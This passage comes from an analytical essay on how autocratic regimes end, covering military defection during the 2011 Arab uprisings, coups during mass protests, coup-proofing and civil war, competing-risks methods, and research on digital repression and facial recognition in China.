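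More recently, the new leader seems to be consolidating power with the help of hardliners close to him (Azizi 2026, *Tehran Games*). In August he put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards during the 1980s war with Iraq, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. On 30 November Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade of Iranian ports.

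By the definition used here, Iran's regime has survived, because its own institutions chose a successor from the inner circle and the same leadership group still governs. The main objection is that the war may have turned a clerical regime into a military one. If Revolutionary Guard commanders now choose the leader and set policy, while the clerics only approve their decisions, a researcher classifying regimes could reasonably record a new one. Doing so now would be premature, since the Guards were already central to Ali Khamenei's rule and outsiders know little about who decides what. The war also makes it hard to say how much the succession procedure helped. Foreign enemies were trying to kill the insiders who might otherwise have fought over the leadership, which gave them a strong reason to agree.

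Nine months is too short to compare with the five-year survival rates, and the new leader's health remains a risk. In May, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that he had met the leader and that the leader's condition was improving. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory implies that a government would say this whether or not it was true.

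## When soldiers and police stop obeying

Most regimes survive a ruler's death because soldiers and police keep obeying the successor. If they stop obeying, even a healthy ruler can lose power within days. Defection means refusing to carry out the ruler's orders, and it includes desertion and changing sides. It plays a part in both the inner-circle and mass-uprising views of how autocracies end. Crowds seldom remove a ruler whose troops will still shoot, and generals who have tolerated a ruler for decades often act only when a crowd has made shooting risky.

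According to *The Role of the Military* (Barany 2011), the rulers of all six countries with considerable bloodshed in the Arab uprisings of 2011 ordered their forces to suppress the protests, with lethal force if necessary. Barany was replying to some commentators who had suggested that the rulers who fell were unwilling to kill their own citizens. The armies' responses differed from country to country, and Barany considers an army's response the most reliable predictor of whether a revolution succeeds.

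### A soldier's choice

In a hypothetical example with invented payoffs, a soldier's unit has orders to fire on a crowd. The consequences of obeying or refusing depend on whether the ruler will survive, which the soldier doesn't know.

| | Ruler survives | Ruler falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier obeys** | 6 (keeps the job) | −4 (trial or disgrace) |
| **Soldier refuses** | −10 (prison or execution) | 6 (keeps the job) |

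With these numbers, the soldier refuses only if they think the ruler's chance of falling is above about 62%. Ties to the crowd lower that threshold. If shooting at people like their own neighbours takes 3 points off the soldier's payoff whether or not the ruler falls, the threshold drops to 50%. An autonomous weapon would have no such ties. Extra pay raises the threshold, from 50% to 55% if a bonus makes an obedient soldier's job worth 9.

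The threshold changes most for soldiers who expect to suffer under any new government. Suppose the soldier feels no tie to the crowd and belongs to a minority that the opposition hates, so that the ruler's fall would leave them 4 points worse off even if they refused to shoot. They have no reason to refuse, however likely the ruler is to fall.

Soldiers also watch other units. For example, a soldier with ties to the crowd will obey if they think the ruler has a 30% chance of falling, but will refuse if a neighbouring battalion's refusal raises that estimate to 55%. Refusals can therefore spread through an army the way protest spreads through a population when people differ in how many others must protest before they join.

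Refusals by soldiers also encourage protesters. *Lessons from the Jasmine and Nile Revolutions* (Bellin 2011) describes a video that spread through Tunisia on 13 January 2011 and appeared to show soldiers shielding protesters from the police. People concluded that they could demonstrate safely, and the next day more than 10,000 gathered in the centre of Tunis. A crowd of that size makes the ruler's fall look more likely, which gives more soldiers a reason to refuse.

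Soldiers can also avoid the choice by arriving late, aiming high or losing their radios. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* distinguishes this shirking from open disobedience and quotes the Serbian organiser Ivan Marovic: "Insubordination is easy to punish, but incompetence is not." In the example, if superiors catch only one shirker in five, a soldier with ties to the crowd will shirk if he has almost any doubt that the ruler will survive. Rulers therefore need someone to watch the soldiers. Syrian deserters told Human Rights Watch that secret service agents accompanied their units in 2011, and that superiors executed soldiers who refused to shoot.

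Generals have to think about the army as a whole. Bellin argues that ordering a professional army to fire on civilians threatens its public standing and discipline, and may lead soldiers to desert, as they did in Iran in 1979. A commander who doubts that the troops will obey may abandon the ruler rather than give the order.

### Four armies in 2011

Ben Ali kept Tunisia's army small and out of politics. It had about 35,000 soldiers, while the Interior Ministry had 130,000 to 150,000 police. By Barany's account, Ben Ali turned to the army when the police could not stop the protests, but the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, rejected the order and placed his men between the police and the crowds. Ben Ali fled on 14 January.

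Egypt's generals had much more to lose. The army ran businesses from farms to household goods without state oversight, and received $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. It hedged for more than two weeks. On 31 January it promised not to use force against the people, but some units detained and abused protesters. Barany thinks the generals turned against Hosni Mubarak because they despised his son and likely heir, Gamal, resented the growing police force, and doubted that their conscripts would shoot protesters. The generals took control on 10 February, and Mubarak resigned the next day.

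In Bahrain, a Sunni monarchy rules a mostly Shia population. It recruits Sunnis and foreigners into its army and has no conscription, because it does not want to train Shia citizens to use weapons. The army put down the uprising with the help of about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates.

Most of Syria's conscripts were Sunni, like most of the population. But Alawites, who were about 12% of the population, made up 80% to 90% of the officers, according to Lutterbeck's *Arab Uprisings and Armed Forces* (2011). The army attacked protesters with tanks, and later with helicopters and warships. Some conscripts deserted, but the officer corps largely stayed loyal.

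Researchers have offered four main explanations for the difference. Bellin stresses how institutionalized an army is, meaning whether it promotes people on merit, follows its own rules and has an identity separate from the ruler's. An institutionalized army can expect to outlive the regime. The other three explanations are sectarian recruitment, conscription and material privilege.

| | Tunisia | Egypt | Bahrain | Syria |
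|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Institutional army** | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| **Sectarian recruitment** | No | No | Yes | Yes, among officers |
| **Conscription** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Material privilege** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for officers |
| **Army crushed the protests** | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Conscription does not explain Syria, and privilege does not explain Egypt. Only institutional character and sectarian recruitment fit all four cases, and they are hard to separate. Lutterbeck treats Syria's army as weakly institutional partly because Alawites dominated it, so the two explanations share some of their evidence. Egypt's army is also a doubtful example of an institutional army. Bellin describes its strong business links with the regime and concedes that it was unclear which side it would take. Sectarian recruitment is easier to observe in advance than institutional character,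 and the choice soldiers face explains why it would matter so much.

Four cases are too few to settle the question, because a yes-or-no trait assigned by coin toss would have a one in 16 chance of matching the pattern in the bottom row. Barany lists around a dozen possible influences, and the chance that at least one of 12 such traits would match is 54%.

The evidence that conscription matters is better outside this group. Lutterbeck lists eight uprisings between 2000 and 2010. All five that succeeded faced conscript armies, while two of the three that failed faced professional ones. The third failure was in Iran in 2009, where the regime relied mainly on volunteer forces. Conscription may also encourage people to protest. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* reports an online experiment during Algeria's 2019 protests, in which people reminded of their army's conscripts expected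 less repression and were more willing to protest. Algerian demonstrators chanted that the army and the people were brothers, according to Brookings' *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika*.

The main objection to the comparison is that it may misdescribe Tunisia and Egypt. Amy Austin Holmes and Kevin Koehler argue in Good Authority that Tunisia's army largely followed orders, including orders to use limited violence, and that it was the Interior Ministry's police who mutinied. They say Egypt's generals removed Mubarak to save the regime and went on protecting him and his family. Barany and Bellin wrote within months of the events, when much about Ben Ali's last days was still unclear, so the story of General Ammar's refusal deserves some caution. If Holmes and Koehler are right, a theory about armies cannot explain why Ben Ali fell, because the mutineers were police, the force he had favoured.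 Even so, neither army carried out a massacre to save its president.

In Libya and Yemen the armies split. Both rulers had divided their forces and given the best units to relatives. Those units mostly kept fighting, while many others deserted or joined the opposition. Yemen's most important defector was General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, an old ally of the president. According to the Belfer Center, his troops followed him partly because he paid their salaries himself. Dividing the forces can also make soldiers harder to supervise, but Dworschak argues in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* that how much this raises the risk of defection depends heavily on why a government divided them.

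### Coups during uprisings

When generals remove a ruler during an uprising, they may be acting for the crowd or against it. *Revolutions and the Military* (Koehler and Albrecht 2019) identifies 77 mass uprisings against non-democratic governments between 1945 and 2014. Each had more than 50,000 participants or 3% of the population, drew on several social groups, and lasted at least a week unless repression or a resignation ended it sooner. The military attempted a coup in 22 of them, and every attempt succeeded.

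Top officers led 18 of the 22 coups, although lower-ranking officers led most coup attempts overall. The rulers they removed had been in office for ten years on average, twice as long as the targets of ordinary coups. Koehler and Albrecht explain that an uprising brings commanders together in crisis meetings, where they can judge one another's loyalty and the mood of the troops. The commanders also want to keep their power. If they fear that junior officers and soldiers will not shoot, removing the president may let them keep the rest of the regime.

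The aftermath of these coups weakly supports this account. Serious instability followed 4 of the 17 with usable data (24%), compared with 12% of ordinary coups. After adjusting for other factors, Koehler and Albrecht estimate that the risk of instability was six times that of an ordinary coup, though one or two cases could change this estimate a lot. They also estimate that the risk of a large move towards autocracy was 2.5 times as high, but this result falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

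Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They studied coup attempts, nonviolent campaigns and year-to-year changes in the Polity score between 1950 and 2019. In non-democracies, a successful coup without popular mobilisation lowered the score by about 1 point in the first year. Mobilisation without a coup raised it by 1.1 points, mobilisation with a successful coup by 1.7, and mobilisation with a failed coup by 2.3. Dahl and Gleditsch argue that a coup exposes divisions in the regime, and that a leader who faces both elite rivals and mass protest has more reason to offer reforms.

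Their example is Portugal in 1974. The officers who overthrew the dictatorship wanted to end its colonial wars and did not set out to create a democracy. Large crowds came out to celebrate afterward, and later demonstrations strengthened the moderates in the military. Portugal is missing from Koehler and Albrecht's list because its crowds came after the coup.

The two studies differ in several other ways that affect their results:

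- **Failed coups.** Dahl and Gleditsch include them and find the largest gains after them. Koehler and Albrecht have none to include.
- **The size and timing of protest.** Dahl and Gleditsch count campaigns with as few as 1,000 participants. They also let the effects of a coup and a campaign overlap when the two happen years apart, with each effect halving every two years.
- **The outcome.** If a country rises from −7 to −3 on the Polity scale, Dahl and Gleditsch record a gain of 4 points, even though it is still an autocracy. Koehler and Albrecht's main test looks for a later fall of at least 3 points, so a country that opened up slightly and then closed again could support both studies.
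- **The government overthrown.** Koehler and Albrecht's 22 coups include some against elected leaders, such as Thailand's Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006 and Egypt's Mohamed Morsi in 2013. When Dahl and Gleditsch add democracies to their sample, the predicted gain from mobilisation with a successful coup shrinks from 1.7 points to about 0.1.

A second test by Koehler and Albrecht helps to reconcile the findings. It measures whether an autocracy reaches a Polity score of 6, close to full democracy, in the year of a coup or the two years after it. Added together, their estimates imply that a successful coup without a mass uprising roughly doubles the odds of reaching that score, compared with a period that has neither. An uprising without a coup multiplies the odds by more than eight, while an uprising with a coup again only doubles them. On these figures, a coup during an uprising is no worse for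 democracy than any other coup, but it removes most of the advantage that the uprising would have brought.

The generals' intervention may not have caused that loss, since they may step in where an uprising was unlikely to produce democracy anyway. But Koehler and Albrecht's test better measures whether autocracy ends, because it requires a country to come near full democracy. Dahl and Gleditsch's results are better evidence that coups during popular mobilisation can loosen an autocracy. Egypt's autocracy loosened first, with competitive elections after Mubarak fell, but the army overthrew the winner a year after he took office.

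### Stopping protest before soldiers have to choose

A ruler who prevents mass protests doesn't need the army to shoot protesters. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance each year of facing an uprising that the police cannot contain, and the army would refuse to fire 40% of the time. The regime then has a 4% chance of falling this way each year. Halving the chance of an uprising reduces that to 2%, even if the soldiers are no more loyal.

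Secret police specialise in this preventive repression, acting against opponents before they mobilise. They use informers, surveillance and torture to find organisers, and their reputation frightens other people into staying at home. In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) compiled data on secret police and compared it with protest in 111 non-democracies between 1962 and 2010. They counted a force as secret police only if it targeted political opponents, answered directly to the ruler, kept its members and operations secret, specialised in political intelligence, and used violent methods such as arbitrary arrest.

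Choulis and colleagues found that countries had less protest in years when they had secret police. The difference was 0.27 on an index that combines eight protest datasets, which is larger than the fall in South Africa after the first multiparty elections of 1994. The result held when they controlled for rival armed forces and for the ruler's personal control of the regime, but it was less certain when they compared years within a single regime.

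A ruler who creates a secret police force may also ban parties or close newspapers in the same year, so the study's estimate of the police's effect may partly reflect those measures. The study also records only whether a force existed, so it cannot show whether a larger or better-equipped one prevents more protest.

Secret police can provoke protest too. Choulis and colleagues cite research finding that Polish communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to protest under communism, and that political imprisonment in East Germany led to more protest. Preventing protest for years also does not make soldiers loyal when it breaks out. Romania's Securitate had about 450,000 informers in 1989, roughly one for every 50 people, but the army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu that December.

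### Bangladesh and Syria in 2024

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009, and elections had become increasingly unfair. In July 2024 students protested against a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Police and ruling-party supporters attacked the protesters, and the government shut down the internet and sent in the army to enforce a curfew. The protests grew into a campaign for Hasina's resignation. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces.

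On 4 August, after about 90 people had died in a single day, Hasina announced a new curfew, and protesters called for a march on the capital. That night the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals online. Officers said afterwards that the generals had decided not to fire on civilians, and that Waker had told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not enforce the curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day as crowds approached her residence. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus took over, and the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the election of February 2026.

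Bangladesh fits the institutional explanation best. Its army earned money and prestige from UN peacekeeping missions. It could have lost those missions by carrying out a massacre, and it could expect to keep them under another government. Conscription cannot explain the army's refusal, because its soldiers are volunteers. Family ties did not save Hasina either, although Waker had married into her extended family and she had appointed him only weeks earlier. Bellin had expected kinship ties to a ruler to make an army less likely to abandon that ruler. The police kept shooting until the end, so the army's refusal was enough to bring Hasina down without theirs.

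Syria's army held together in 2011 but collapsed in 11 days in 2024. On 27 November a rebel coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. It took most of Aleppo within a few days, then Hama and Homs, and entered Damascus on 8 December. Soldiers abandoned their positions and changed into civilian clothes. Bashar al-Assad, whose family had ruled for 54 years, flew to Moscow.

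The officer corps was still largely Alawite, so sectarian recruitment alone does not predict whether an army will fight. Many soldiers earned only about $20 a month, and some bribed their officers to let them stay home. Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and Iran began to withdraw its personnel. Soldiers who had relied on these allies to win their battles could see that help was not coming.

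The earlier example shows how this could change the mind of a soldier who would once have obeyed whatever happened. Suppose the job is now worth 1 instead of 6, and a deserter loses only 2 if the ruler survives, because the officers are leaving too. The rebels also promise safety to soldiers who lay down their arms, so a deserter loses nothing if the ruler falls. The soldier then deserts once they think the ruler has more than a 43% chance of falling. Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, after Aleppo had fallen. In the example, a rise of that size lifts the threshold only to 47%.

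Alawite soldiers had good reason to fear a new government. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists attacked the new security forces, government troops and allied fighters killed hundreds of Alawite civilians on Syria's coast. Fear of a new government had helped hold the officer corps together in 2011, but in 2024 the army was poorly paid and expected Assad to lose, and this fear was not enough to make soldiers fight for him.

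## Whether closing one route to collapse opens another

Syria had a string of successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad led the last of them, and no coup succeeded in the next 54 years. The Assads may have gained decades in power by packing the officer corps with Alawites. But they also ended up with an army that could not stop the insurgents in 2024, so they may have replaced some of the risk of a coup with a risk of defeat by insurgents. A ruler gains less from making coups impossible if discontent, or the weaknesses that the precautions create, will bring the regime down some other way.

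### What a closed route is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 5% chance of ending each year, so its median remaining life is about 13.5 years. Coups account for 2.5 percentage points of that risk, uprisings for 1.75, and everything else, such as invasions and lost elections, for 0.75. Let *c* be the risk from the route a ruler closes, and *o* the combined risk from the other routes. If a share *s* of *c* returns through those other routes, the regime's new yearly chance of ending is *o* + *s* × *c*.

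| What happens | Failure rate per year | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| All routes stay open | 5% | 13.5 years |
| Coups vanish and none of their risk returns | 2.5% | 27 years |
| Coups vanish and half of their risk returns | 3.75% | 18 years |
| Coups and uprisings vanish and none of their risk returns | 0.75% | 92 years |

If *s* is zero, the ruler keeps the whole benefit. If *s* is 1, the regime will fall in a different way but no later, and if *s* is above 1, it will fall sooner. The share can be negative, because a measure against coups may also make uprisings less likely.

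Demographers do a similar calculation when they estimate how much longer people would live without a particular disease. *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy* (2026), for example, sets deaths from one cause to zero and leaves the other death rates unchanged. *Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia* warns that this assumption may be wrong when diseases share risk factors such as smoking. If deaths from other causes fell as well, people would gain more years than the calculation shows.

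The routes that stay open limit how much a ruler can gain by closing others. Even if the ruler in the example prevented every coup, the median couldn't rise above 27 years while the other routes still carried a risk of 2.5% a year. Closing a route also adds more time when fewer others remain. Preventing uprisings adds about 7.5 years if coups are still possible, but about 65 years if coups have already been prevented. If both were prevented but a tenth of their risk returned by other routes, the median would be 59 years instead of 92.

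### Coup-proofing and civil war

The best-studied trade-off is between coups and civil war in Africa. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, asked why African rulers expel whole ethnic groups from government when this may start a war. Where leaders of several groups share control of the army, each has reason to fear that another will strike first. A ruler can remove the danger of a coup by expelling an ally and the ally's followers, but they may still have the soldiers, money and foreign contacts to fight from outside the government.

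Roessler combined data on which ethnic groups held power with new data on the ethnicity of coup and rebellion leaders. He found that excluding an ethnic group from power "substitutes civil war risk for coup risk". Rulers were especially likely to expel the people who had helped them take power. In the first three years after a purge, those former allies and their ethnic group were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime.

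Chad had a war of this kind. In 1989 President Hissène Habré accused his former army chief, Idriss Déby, of plotting a coup. Déby escaped to Sudan, raised a force there and took the capital in December 1990.

The figure of 16 probably overstates the effect of a purge. Groups at the top of a regime seldom need to rebel, so the starting risk is low. Rulers also tend to expel allies they already suspect, some of whom might have rebelled anyway.

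Keeping rivals in government raises the risk of a coup. A review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) of Roessler's 2016 book, *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, explains that including more groups leaves less for existing allies, who then have more reason to attempt a coup. A second review adds that rulers share power more when both the government and its challengers are strong. When they do, rebellion becomes less likely and a coup more likely.

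Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, tested whether rival armed forces have a similar effect. For 49 African states between 1970 and 2000, he counted the ground forces, such as presidential guards and gendarmes, that could realistically fight a coup. With other conditions at their median, the yearly chance that a civil conflict would begin was 1.1% with one such force, 1.8% with two, 3.2% with three and 5.9% with four. A conflict counted if it killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. Each extra force multiplied the odds of conflict by about 1.7, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1.1 to 2.8.

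Powell suggests several reasons why measures against coups would help rebels. Rulers give the best weapons and training to the guard, promote loyal but incompetent officers, and stop army units from communicating with one another. In Guinea, Sékou Touré put illiterate soldiers in command. In Zaire, the air force accidentally bombed Zairian ground troops during fighting in Shaba province. Mobutu Sese Seko had better units, but he would not send them to the front, even in the 1996–1997 war, when rebels ended his 32-year rule.

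A ruler's willingness to use the guard seems to matter as much as the weakness of the army. *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell 2017), a later study of 107 countries under authoritarian rule between 1971 and 2011, found that rival forces raised the risk of civil conflict only where a coup was fairly likely. For a country scoring 3 on Powell's scale of rival forces, the yearly chance of a new conflict was 1.5% if there was almost no danger of a coup, 2.7% if the predicted chance of a coup attempt was 10%, and 5.8% if it was 20%. Powell excluded conflicts that were really violent coups, which would have inflated the result.

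His explanation is that rulers who fear a coup keep their best troops in the capital. Saddam Hussein sent most of his Republican Guard against Iran in 1986, but only when Iranian forces were about 100 km from Baghdad and losing the war could have driven him from office.

Neither study proves that rival forces cause civil war. A ruler who sees a rebellion coming may create a new militia to fight it, and a country divided enough to need several guards may be prone to war anyway. But the later study's result is harder to explain this way, because rival forces made no difference where coups were unlikely.

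A higher risk of civil war also doesn't necessarily mean that a regime is more likely to fall. Powell points out that a loyal guard may hold the capital while rebels control the countryside. In 1991, after the Gulf War, an uprising spread across southern Iraq within a week, but Baghdad stayed quiet and Saddam survived. Coups have removed more than five times as many leaders as rebellions have, so it may be sensible for a ruler to risk a rebellion to avoid a coup.

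We can estimate how sensible this trade is by combining Powell's African figures with two invented ones. Suppose that going from one rival force to four cuts the yearly risk of losing power in a coup from 5% to 3%, and that one civil conflict in ten eventually ends the regime. In Powell's figures, the extra forces raise the chance of a new conflict by 4.8 points. That adds about 0.5 points to the risk of losing power, which offsets about a quarter of the 2-point reduction in coup risk. The trade would be a bad one only if more than 40% of the conflicts ended the regime.

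That calculation leaves out the possibility that a civil war raises the risk of coups again. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth 2020) cites earlier research that found coup attempts about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Nearly a quarter of all attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. If the ruler's new guards had cut the risk from coups to 3% and a civil war then raised it by 82%, the risk would be about 5.5%, higher than before the guards existed.

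Mali's elected president, Amadou Toumani Touré, lost power in much this way. The country had an army of 7,300 and a paramilitary force of 4,800, including a presidential guard. It had gone two decades without a coup. Early in 2012 soldiers complained that the government was not giving them the means to fight rebels in the north, and in March a mutiny over the war turned into a coup.

Closing one route to collapse can also open another after the ruler has left. Siaka Stevens disarmed Sierra Leone's army, relied on a separate security force and retired peacefully in 1985. A rebellion began under his successor in 1991, and junior officers sent to fight it overthrew the government the next year. A study that followed only Stevens would miss this and count his strategy as a complete success.

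### Threats from the elite and from the masses

Rulers may face a similar trade-off between insiders and the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that rulers respond to threats by changing the size of their winning coalition, the supporters they need to stay in power. A ruler who fears a revolt can enlarge the coalition, for example by letting opposition parties compete, so that more people benefit from the government. A ruler who fears a coup can shrink it by purging disloyal members. Since a ruler who faces both dangers can't do both at once, he has to guess which is greater.

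Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 162 countries, including democracies. They first estimated the yearly risk of a revolution and of a coup from economic conditions, protest, the leader's health and other factors. They then looked at how the size of the coalition changed over three years, on a 0-to-1 scale based on factors such as the independence of opposition parties. A 10-point increase in the predicted risk of revolution was associated with the coalition widening by about 0.014, while the same increase in the predicted risk of a coup was associated with it narrowing by about 0.039. When leaders were in greater danger of losing office, changes in both directions were larger and harder to predict.

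These results suggest that rulers act as if they faced a trade-off, but they do not show that the trade-off exists. To show that, a study would have to follow rulers after a purge and see whether revolts became more likely. In the estimates, revolutions and coups were both most likely where the coalition was medium-sized, so a ruler with such a coalition may eventually reduce both risks by making it much smaller, although shrinking it can be dangerous.

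Each threat can also make the other more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a large crowd makes insiders doubt that the ruler will survive to reward them, which gives them a reason to plot. They also argue that crowds can gather more safely when insiders are disloyal. The 22 coups that Koehler and Albrecht found during mass uprisings fit this account.

If some coups happen only because of uprisings, a ruler who prevents uprisings also prevents those coups, so the total risk falls by more than it would if the two routes were independent. Suppose that 1 of the 2.5 points of coup risk in the first example exists only when crowds are in the streets. Preventing uprisings then removes 2.75 points of risk instead of 1.75, and the median remaining life rises to about 30 years instead of 21.

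Shih and Liu's *Threats and Political Instability* describes another link between outside threats and coups. In their model, dictators tolerate dangerous lieutenants because they are good at dealing with threats to the regime, and the lieutenants meanwhile build their own power bases. A ruler who faced fewer such threats, or had another way to deal with them, would have less need for people capable of leading a coup.

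### Why the historical record cannot settle it

The mix of routes can change even when the routes are independent, so a changing mix is not enough to show substitution. If 100 regimes each face a yearly risk of 2.5% from coups and 2.5% from everything else, about 32 will fall to coups and 32 to other causes within 20 years. If coups were impossible, the yearly risk from other causes would still be 2.5%, but about 40 regimes would fall to them because more would survive long enough to do so.

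Djuve and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the share of existing regimes that each route ended each year. Like coups and uprisings, endings in which incumbents liberalised have come in waves since 1789, peaking in the 1820s, the 1860s and around the end of the Cold War. Coups have declined since the 1970s and uprisings have recently returned, which suggests that uprisings have partly replaced coups. Full replacement would have kept the total rate of breakdown about the same, but relatively few regimes have broken down since 1995.

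That is some evidence against full substitution, but it isn't strong, because the world also became richer and more democratic and the data include democracies. At other times, several routes became more common together. In 1848, uprisings overthrew some European governments and frightened others into liberalising, and that December Prussia's rulers carried out a self-coup against the new order. A shared cause, such as an economic crisis, can raise several risks at once and hide any substitution between them.

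Even perfect records of how and when regimes fell would not show whether the routes were independent. Two hypothetical worlds could have identical records, with 5% of regimes falling each year, half to coups and half to uprisings. In the first world, the two dangers are unrelated. In the second, a fatal crisis strikes 5% of regimes each year, and it is random whether the generals or the crowds act first. If coups became impossible, the failure rate would drop to 2.5% in the first world but stay at 5% in the second, because uprisings would bring down the regimes that coups otherwise would have.

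Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. A model with independent causes can exactly reproduce any records of death from several causes, so a good fit is no evidence of independence. In a constructed example with two causes of death, about 61% of a population would reach age 5 if only the first cause existed. A calculation that wrongly assumed independence would put the figure at 17% under the stronger of the two links between the causes that he considered.

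Researchers therefore need information beyond the records. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which other measured characteristics can solve the problem. Elwert's *Non-Independence in Competing Risk Models* describes Sanford Gordon's method for estimating, rather than assuming, whether two risks rise together or offset each other.

The problem is harder when people see one danger coming and leave by another route to avoid it. Fukumoto (2009), in *Systematically Dependent Competing Risks and Strategic Retirement*, gives the example of politicians who retire because they expect to lose the next election. A commonly used model underestimates how often they do this. A ruling party that allows a fair election because it fears an uprising would cause the same error, since researchers would record an election loss and no uprising.

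The most convincing evidence that the routes are independent would come from rulers whose risk of a coup fell for a reason unrelated to their other problems. The routes would be independent if these rulers' regimes kept falling by other routes at the same yearly rate as similar regimes where coups remained likely. Such cases are hard to find. For example, a foreign patron that promised to reverse coups would probably also help the ruler against rebels, lowering both risks.

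The test would also need many regimes. Suppose researchers spent 20 years following 100 regimes where coups had become impossible. About 40 would fall by other routes if none of the coup risk shifted to those routes, and about 53 if half of it did. Even with a comparison group of another 100 regimes, that difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. For comparison, Geddes and colleagues recorded 226 breakdowns of all kinds in 65 years.

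## What digital surveillance has done to protest and regime survival so far

Autocrats have used digital surveillance mainly to prevent mass uprisings, one of the ways their regimes end. If it works, protest should decline, and regimes should last longer unless they fall in some other way instead. So far there is reasonable evidence of less protest, but little evidence that regimes last longer.

### Digital repression across autocracies

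*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) scored autocracies on digital repression between 2001 and 2017 by combining experts' ratings of six government practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and creating state-controlled social media. Only monitoring is surveillance in the ordinary sense, and some of the other practices need little technology. Eritrea and Tajikistan scored higher than their technical capacity would suggest, probably because a government can cut off the internet without being able to analyse what people do on it.

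To estimate the effect on protest, they compared each regime with itself over time. When a regime's score rose by one point, a little more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one anti-government protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so this is a relative reduction of a little under a tenth. A second measure, based on the number of protests, fell by roughly 6% to 10%. Both measures include small gatherings that pose no threat to a regime.

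Cambodia shows how hard this pattern is to interpret. Thousands protested after a fraudulent election in July 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province, and in late 2014 created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Recorded protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used force against the protesters, and the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the Cyber War Team existed.

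When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, a digital repression score one point higher was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average risk of 3.7%. That would be a large effect, but it was not statistically significant with more standard methods. When they compared each regime with itself over time, an increase in digital repression made almost no difference to its risk of collapse.

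This is consistent with the finding on protest. By their count, protests toppled 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, and coups about 9%. Protest therefore accounted for about 0.9 points of the yearly risk of collapse. If digital repression reduces dangerous protests by the same proportion as small ones, a one-point increase in digital repression would lower that risk by less than 0.1 points. In a sample of only 41 collapses, that would mean about one fewer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

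The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the larger estimate. Elections ended about as many regimes as protests did, often during protests. Even if we count both, a one-point increase would have to prevent about three-quarters of these endings to lower the yearly risk by 1.3 points. More likely, the regimes with the most digital repression were sturdier for other reasons.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

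The best evidence on a particular technology comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. The researchers searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 purchases from facial-recognition companies by police and other public security bodies. They matched these with 9,267 episodes of local unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020.

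Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads police to buy the technology. A simple comparison could mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for cameras. They therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather on a particular day but has little to do with a police department's budget. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere in China that day best predicted local unrest. Thunder was especially useful. They could then look at what police bought after unrest that the weather had helped cause.

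Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases in the next quarter by about 0.2 standard deviations in a simple comparison, and by 0.35 to 0.38 in estimates that used the weather to predict unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

To test whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues looked at later weather of the kind that usually brings unrest. This weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures where the police's accumulated purchases of facial recognition were one standard deviation higher. The effect was about half its usual size where police had also bought more cameras to use with the software. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

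This second finding is less secure than the first because police chose how much software to buy, whereas they could not control the weather. Police who bought more may have been more effective in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for this by looking at facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and other public bodies, and found that it did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather. That makes it less likely that well-run local government explains the result. But the estimate for police software alone was not statistically significant by the usual standard in two of its four versions.

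The unrest was also mostly minor. About a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats to boycott. Local officials might have kept some unrest out of the news, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which the authorities want to censor to different degrees. None of this unrest came close to ending Communist Party rule, and Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

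### Why better technology leads to more prevention

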